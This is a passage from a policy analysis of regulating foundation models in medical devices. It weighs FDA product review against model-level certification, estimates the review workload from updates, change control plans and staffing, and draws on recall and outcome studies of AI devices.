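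The developer is also the only company that can remove a defect from the model. A sponsor that discovers the insulin confusion can add a warning to its instructions or a filter to its code. That protects its own patients, but the other 49 products still have the defect, and their sponsors may not know about it. A regulator with authority over the developer could order one correction for all 50 products.

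Another advantage is that the review happens before the product reaches the market. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* argues that premarket review makes the manufacturer prove that a product is safe, so that the public does not have to prove that it caused harm. For a foundation model, this burden would fall on the company that chose the training data and knows the most about the model.

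### Safe for what?

The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks for a stated use, so a treatment with severe side effects may be acceptable for cancer but not for a headache. A general-purpose model has no stated use, so reviewers have no specific benefit to weigh against its risks. If they demanded an insulin error rate of one in 100,000, they would keep the example model out of the scribe, where its errors do little harm. If they accepted one in 1,000, the insulin adviser's sponsor would learn almost nothing from the approval.

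After studying the FDA as a template for regulating AI, the AI Now Institute (2024) similarly found that the agency's approach applies best to finished applications, where regulators can check whether a product is safe and effective. It said that reviewing the foundation model presents "potentially intractable challenges". Even the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants such review, says that regulators must consider where people will use a system and how competent those users are.

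The objection is weak for weapons and cyberattacks. Reviewers can specify a threat instead of a use, and everyday benefits such as better cover letters would not justify giving instructions for making a virus. For medicine, supporters of model approval have to argue instead that a component can have its own certificate.

The FAA certifies aircraft engines separately from the airplanes that use them. An engine's maker has to show, for instance, that the engine can take in a bird without breaking apart dangerously, and the certificate comes with operating limits. The airplane's maker must show that the whole aircraft is safe with that engine installed. Boeing and Airbus have both built airliners that use versions of the CFM56 engine, and each company needed its own certificate for the airplane. If the FAA finds a defect in an engine, it can order repairs on every aircraft that uses that engine.

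In medicine, a frontier model is closer to an airplane's engine than to the whole airplane, which is Amodei's comparison. A certificate for the model would record how it did on specified tests and where it is known to fail, and the FDA would still authorize the insulin adviser as a finished product. The certificate would resemble the master file that the FDA has suggested, except that developers would have to apply for it and could be refused.

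The comparison between engines and models fails in two ways. An engine does the same job on every airplane, so its maker can state temperature and speed limits for the airplane's designer to stay within. Limiting a model's temperature setting, which controls how random its output is, would not stop it from confusing two kinds of insulin. The certificate also gives the sponsor the model's failure rate only on the reviewers' questions, which may differ from those the sponsor's patients ask.

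An airline also knows which engine is on the wing, and the manufacturer cannot replace it overnight, as a developer can replace a model. It may be unclear whether a changed model counts as a new one, since the developer might have retrained it completely, or only changed its standing instructions or given it a search tool. A certificate would therefore have to specify which version it covers and which changes would invalidate it.

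### One mistake, fifty products

If reviewers wrongly approve one device, the mistake affects that device. If they wrongly approve a model, it affects everything built on the model.

Suppose 50 products will use a model with a serious hidden defect. A model reviewer with full access has a 90% chance of finding it. A reviewer looking at one product has only a 10% chance, but once anyone finds the defect, the FDA stops authorizing products that have it. If the reviewers' chances are independent, the results are:

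| Who reviews | Products authorized with the defect, on average | Chance that all 50 have it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviewer only | 5 | 10% |
| Product reviewers only | 9 | 0.5% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.05% |

Critics are right that relying on a single review of the model is risky. In this example, it does better on average than product reviews, but it is 20 times as likely to leave the defect in every product. Using both is much better than using either alone, though the advantage shrinks if product reviewers trust the model's certificate and stop looking for defects, or if all reviewers use the same benchmark and so miss the same defects.

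Defenders of model approval can also argue that a regulator could reverse a release in all 50 products with one order. But that order could disable all 50 at once, including some that patients rely on every day, so a regulator might hesitate to issue it. The regulator would probably also need a less drastic option, such as an order to keep the old version running in medical products while the developer fixes the problem.

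### Models that anyone can alter

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and retrain it. Approval of the original is then little evidence of how the retrained copies behave. A person with modest equipment may be able to train away a model's refusal to discuss weapons. No regulator can recall files that are already on thousands of computers.

Before an open model is released, reviewers could try to remove its safeguards and judge the most dangerous version they can produce. A capable model might fail this test even if nearly everyone who downloaded it would use it harmlessly. Developers who publish weights would therefore face a stricter standard than those who keep control of their models. The difference seems justified for risks like biological weapons, because a developer that keeps the weights private can still correct a mistake after release.

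The thresholds also need careful design. If a startup retrains a downloaded model using a thousandth of the original computing, and the law counts only the new training, the altered model falls far below the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations and needs no approval. If the law counts the original training too, a hospital that adjusts an open model to its own records could be regulated as a frontier developer. A test of company size would exempt the hospital, but it would also exempt a reckless startup.

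Altering a certified model is less of a problem in medical uses, because the sponsor is still responsible for the finished device. But the sponsor might wrongly treat the original certificate as evidence about the altered model.

### What reviewers can find out

Developers know far more about their models than any reviewer does. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on a model's risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) points to Amodei's admission that, in those reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

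The FDA has the same difficulty with devices, since sponsors run most of the tests. It copes partly by agreeing on methods beforehand and inspecting the company. A developer's claims about a general model are harder to check this way because there are so many tests the developer could have run and chose not to. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, warns that there is no transparency if only the laboratories can tell whether the standards still measure anything. It proposes binding federal standards and would require developers to disclose, within four business days, material changes in their oversight of automated research. Device sponsors could benefit from a similar notice whenever a model's medical answers change.

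Amodei's reply is the embedded evaluators, whom he likens to bank examiners. He first proposed them in a September essay, and Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic had invited its evaluators in and could presumably ask them to leave. The November plan partly addresses this objection by backing the evaluators with a government power to block models. It doesn't address Karpf's broader complaint that the industry should not be designing its own oversight.

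The evaluators would also need enough time and staff. Because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government team might work faster than a new industry of private assessors. But those five companies supply models to many medical products, and the evaluators would be experts in cyberattacks and biological weapons. They might have no reason to ask whether a new version was worse with insulin, even if an engineer in the same office knew that it was.

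## How the review workload grows

Evaluators posted inside five companies might keep up with the number of new models, but the FDA has to keep up with all the products built on them. The agency lost about a fifth of its staff while the number of AI devices was growing quickly.

### What the FDA handles now

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI devices from 1995 to June 2026. The yearly number rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025. The FDA authorized 181 in the first half of 2026, only five more than in the first half of 2025, though it may still add late entries to the list.

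A product appears on the list again each time the FDA authorizes a new version. When Alshahrani merged entries with matching names and makers, about 1,195 distinct devices remained, so roughly a quarter of AI authorizations seem to have gone to later versions of existing products. Another quarter of the list is scanners and other imaging equipment with built-in AI. Few entries resemble an insulin adviser that runs on another company's language model.

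Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, calculated how long the FDA took over 952 AI submissions. The table sets their medians beside the fees for fiscal 2027, from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*:

| Route | Median review | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 134 days | $28,653 | $7,163 |
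| De Novo | 264 days | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| PMA (only four devices) | 349 days | $636,732 | $159,183 |

Applicants account for some of the review time because they have to answer the FDA's questions. In the agency's office for neurological devices, 510(k)s submitted in fiscal 2025 spent an average of 77 days with the FDA and 65 with applicants, according to the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026).

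AI devices also compete for reviewers with every other kind of device. The FDA received 4,151 510(k) submissions and 69 De Novo requests in fiscal 2025, according to its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, a summary of the agency's draft agreement with industry on fees and deadlines.

The agency's device center had 2,260 employees in 2024. MedTech Dive cites a ProPublica report that the center later lost about 22% of its workforce. Submissions of all kinds meanwhile rose from 20,727 to 21,780. The center did not publish a staff total for 2025, but if the 22% applies to the 2024 total, the load rose from about nine submissions per employee to about 12.

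The center was still on track to meet its main review deadlines in 2025. But it had missed the goal it shares with industry for total time on 510(k)s submitted in fiscal 2024, according to the FDA. In the first half of 2026, the average 510(k) took about 156 days, seven or eight more than a year earlier (MedTech Dive). The draft agreement would lower the target for total time from 128 days to 112 by 2032 (MedTech Dive) and drop the current agreement's annual hiring targets.

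Applicants have problems with the FDA's feedback as well as the speed of its reviews. Lawyers told MedTech Dive that the agency's letters about deficient applications had become less detailed. One company received advice on how to analyze its AI's performance, then learned a year later that the agency had changed its expectations. The FDA is hiring again, but a new reviewer takes two to three years to train.

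### How often models change

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, and ChatGPT's paying users had GPT-5.6 by July 2026. A sponsor that filed a 510(k) on the day GPT-5 came out and waited the median 134 days would have received clearance about a week after GPT-5.2 came out. This timeline excludes the months the sponsor would have needed to test GPT-5 before filing.

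A sponsor can ignore a new release, but it has to act when the provider retires the model its device uses. Models' lifetimes vary a lot. OpenAI withdrew its preview of GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July 2025, less than five months after launch, yet kept a June 2023 version of GPT-4 running for more than two years. Anthropic retired the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet after about a year, with less than three months' notice, which is shorter than the median 510(k) review.

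### Counting the reviews

A simple formula shows how these facts combine:

yearly reviews = *N* + *A* × *u* × (1 − *s*)

Sponsors submit *N* new products a year, and *A* authorized products are already on the market. Each authorized product has *u* updates a year that would ordinarily need review, and change control plans cover a share *s* of those updates.

If the FDA had authorized 1,000 products built on foundation models and each had four such updates a year, the updates alone would bring 4,000 reviews a year. Both numbers are assumptions, and the first is far above the current number. Those 4,000 reviews would be nearly as many as all the 510(k)s the FDA received in fiscal 2025 and about 12 times the 335 AI devices it authorized in 2025. If plans covered 90% of the updates, the FDA would still have 400 to review, more than its AI device authorizations in 2025.

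| Products | Updates per product | Share covered by plans | Update reviews a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | None | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 16.7% | About 3,330 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 90% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 95% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1 | None | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 90% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 90% | 1,200 |

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports the 16.7% figure, which is the share of AI devices authorized in 2024 that had a plan. It probably overstates how much plans currently help, because a device's plan may not cover a given update. UpDoc's plan, for instance, does not cover replacing the language model. For a rented model, the real value of *s* may be close to zero.

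Because the three inputs multiply, halving the number of products, the updates or the share of updates that plans don't cover halves the number of reviews. Plans can achieve the largest reduction because the uncovered share can be cut further than the other two inputs. But when coverage is high, a small drop in it adds many reviews. If coverage falls from 95% to 90%, the number of reviews doubles.

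The number of updates depends heavily on how long developers supply old versions. In the earlier example of a developer that releases three versions a year, supplying each for 24 months instead of 12 let a sponsor filing 510(k)s adopt every fourth version instead of every one. For 1,000 products, that cuts reviews from 3,000 a year to 750 without any change control plans. Contracts between developers and sponsors for longer supply could therefore save the FDA more work than change control plans do now.

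The number of products is harder to limit because it accumulates. If the FDA authorized 200 products a year and none left the market, there would be 1,000 after five years and 2,000 after ten. If each product had four updates a year and plans covered 90% of them, the FDA would be reviewing more updates than new products after two and a half years. By year ten, it would be reviewing 800 updates and 200 new products a year.

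Fees would pay for some of the extra work. About half of 510(k) submitters qualify for the small-business rate, so 4,000 reviews would bring in roughly $71 million at 2027 prices. That would pay for many new reviewers, but training them would take at least two years. A sponsor with a single product would pay about $115,000 a year for four reviews at the standard rate, so it might reasonably keep an old, worse model for as long as it could.

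### The same count for models and hospitals

Reviewing models rather than products would require far fewer reviews. If five developers each released four versions a year, a regulator would review 20 models a year. Each review could take up to 200 times as much work as a 510(k) without the total exceeding the work of 4,000 product reviews.

Even with fewer reviews, the makers of the 1,000 products would still have to test each new version with their own instructions, filters and patients, for a total of 4,000 rounds of testing. Change control plans don't reduce that number either, since a sponsor must still test each update, as the maker of Fibresolve did.

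Deployers do the most checks. If 5,000 hospitals each used 20 AI tools and checked each tool once a year, they would do 100,000 checks a year. Repeating the check after each of four updates would take 400,000.

| Arrangement | Assumptions | Government reviews a year | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each product, no plans | 1,000 products, four updates | 4,000, plus new products | 4,000 rounds of testing by sponsors |
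| Each product, with plans | Plans cover 90% | 400, plus new products | 4,000 rounds of testing by sponsors |
| Each model | Five developers, four versions | 20 | 4,000 rounds of testing by sponsors |
| Each deployer | 5,000 hospitals, 20 tools | None | 100,000 to 400,000 checks by hospitals |

The jobs counted in these numbers differ greatly in size. A hospital's check might take a week, while a model review might occupy a team for months. At 40 hours per check, a hospital with 20 tools would spend 800 hours a year, a little less than half of one employee's time. If it repeated the checks after every update, it would spend 3,200 hours. A university hospital could staff that, but many small hospitals could not.

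Hospitals would repeat much of this work, so sharing results would help more than working faster. If 50 similar hospitals accepted one another's results, 100,000 checks would become 2,000. In a similar effort, the FDA hired ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical products, to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, according to a news report by 康 (2026), *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*. Participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data, ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory, and the results will go on a public website. As in TEMPO, hospitals will need to record which version of a model produced each result.

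### What does a review buy?

Four thousand reviews would be justified if each prevented substantial harm. The best evidence would come from comparing reviewed products with similar unreviewed ones, but the main studies look at what happened to AI devices after the FDA authorized them.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, specialty and clearance period.

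The analysis did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, and a scanner can have faults unrelated to its AI. This makes the result a weaker argument for requiring more evidence before sale than it appears.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did take hardware into account. They followed 903 AI devices, of which companies had recalled 43:

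| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Had a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Had no such study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Devices without a reported clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one. The gap shrank once the statistical model accounted for hardware and other differences. For a typical radiology device with hardware, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. Clinical studies may well prevent recalls, but these data cannot show by how much. Reported studies may also provide little information. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which examined the same group of devices,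 reports that details of the study's design were given for only four of the 13 recalled devices that had one.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. A company may recall a product over a minor fault, and a program that gives bad advice may stay on sale because nobody notices. Ren and colleagues also searched American adverse event reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found none for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that companies recalled. A regulator that relied on these sources would have had no warning about those 22. A language model's errors might be even harder to spot, since a patient who gets a plausible wrong answer has no reason to report it.

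Some evidence suggests that updates deserve separate attention. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* found that software changes were a notable contributor to recalls of AI devices and recommended thorough verification after each change.

Evidence that patients benefit is much scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of every AI device authorized by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search would have missed unregistered trials and those that did not name the product. Many of the devices also do modest jobs, such as reducing image noise, that don't warrant a trial counting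 deaths. Even so, clearance is little evidence that an AI device makes patients healthier.

None of these studies can show how many bad products the FDA kept off the market, but the agency's own figures give some indication. The neurological devices office accepted 376 510(k) applications for review from fiscal 2025 and had resolved 360 of them by June 2026. It rejected 21, and another 31 ended when the applicant withdrew or stopped responding, so about one in seven resolved applications did not lead to clearance. Applications needed an average of 1.75 rounds of review, so reviewers often found something missing.

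If one in seven of the 4,000 updates had similar trouble, there would be about 570 such updates a year. The real share would probably be lower, since updates tend to be more routine than new devices, and some applications fail because of poor paperwork rather than a dangerous product. But if plans covered 90% of the updates, the sponsors alone would have to catch most of the bad ones.

### Where more capacity could come from

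Since 1997 the law has let the FDA add reviewers by accrediting outside organizations to conduct the main review of some 510(k)s. Of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 437 were eligible for this. The FDA could also exempt whole types of Class II device from the 510(k) requirement. It had been considering this for several kinds of AI radiology device, according to the Congressional Research Service. An exemption would remove the first review and all later ones, so it would save the most review work on products that change often, though these may also be the products that most need repeated review.

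The FDA has its own generative AI tool, Elsa, which the agency's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* describes as a way to help staff with routine tasks. *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the agency launched Elsa 4.0 and moved more than 40 applications and submission systems onto a single data platform.

If such tools halved the staff time that each 510(k) takes, the same reviewers could handle about 8,300 a year, just enough for the current load plus 4,000 updates. But halving the time would require AI to do much more than routine tasks. If reading and summarizing documents is 30% of a reviewer's work and AI cuts the time for it by 80%, the whole review becomes 24% shorter and capacity rises by about a third, to roughly 5,500 a year.

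Automated testing could save sponsors even more. If each of the 4,000 rounds of testing used 1,000 cases, clinicians would have to grade four million answers. At three minutes each, that would take 200,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 100 clinicians. If an AI judge graded everything and clinicians checked 5% of its decisions, five would be enough. The FDA could also run its own tests on a new model the day it came out, in every product whose sponsor had given the agency access, instead of reading a sponsor's account months later. A review of that kind might take days. AI can already do most of the mechanical work, so current review times are a poor guide to how fast reviews could be.

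Running the tests faster would not make them more realistic. In the randomized trial of chatbots described earlier, tests with simulated patients failed to predict how real people would fare. Even four million cases would not reveal an error that the device and its AI judge share. Regulators would need a different model as the judge and would need clinicians to write cases about problems that no model had raised.

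People would also have to set the pass marks. In the earlier example of the insulin adviser's update, software could find the 20 new mistakes in seconds, but somebody would still have to decide whether the better average justified those mistakes.
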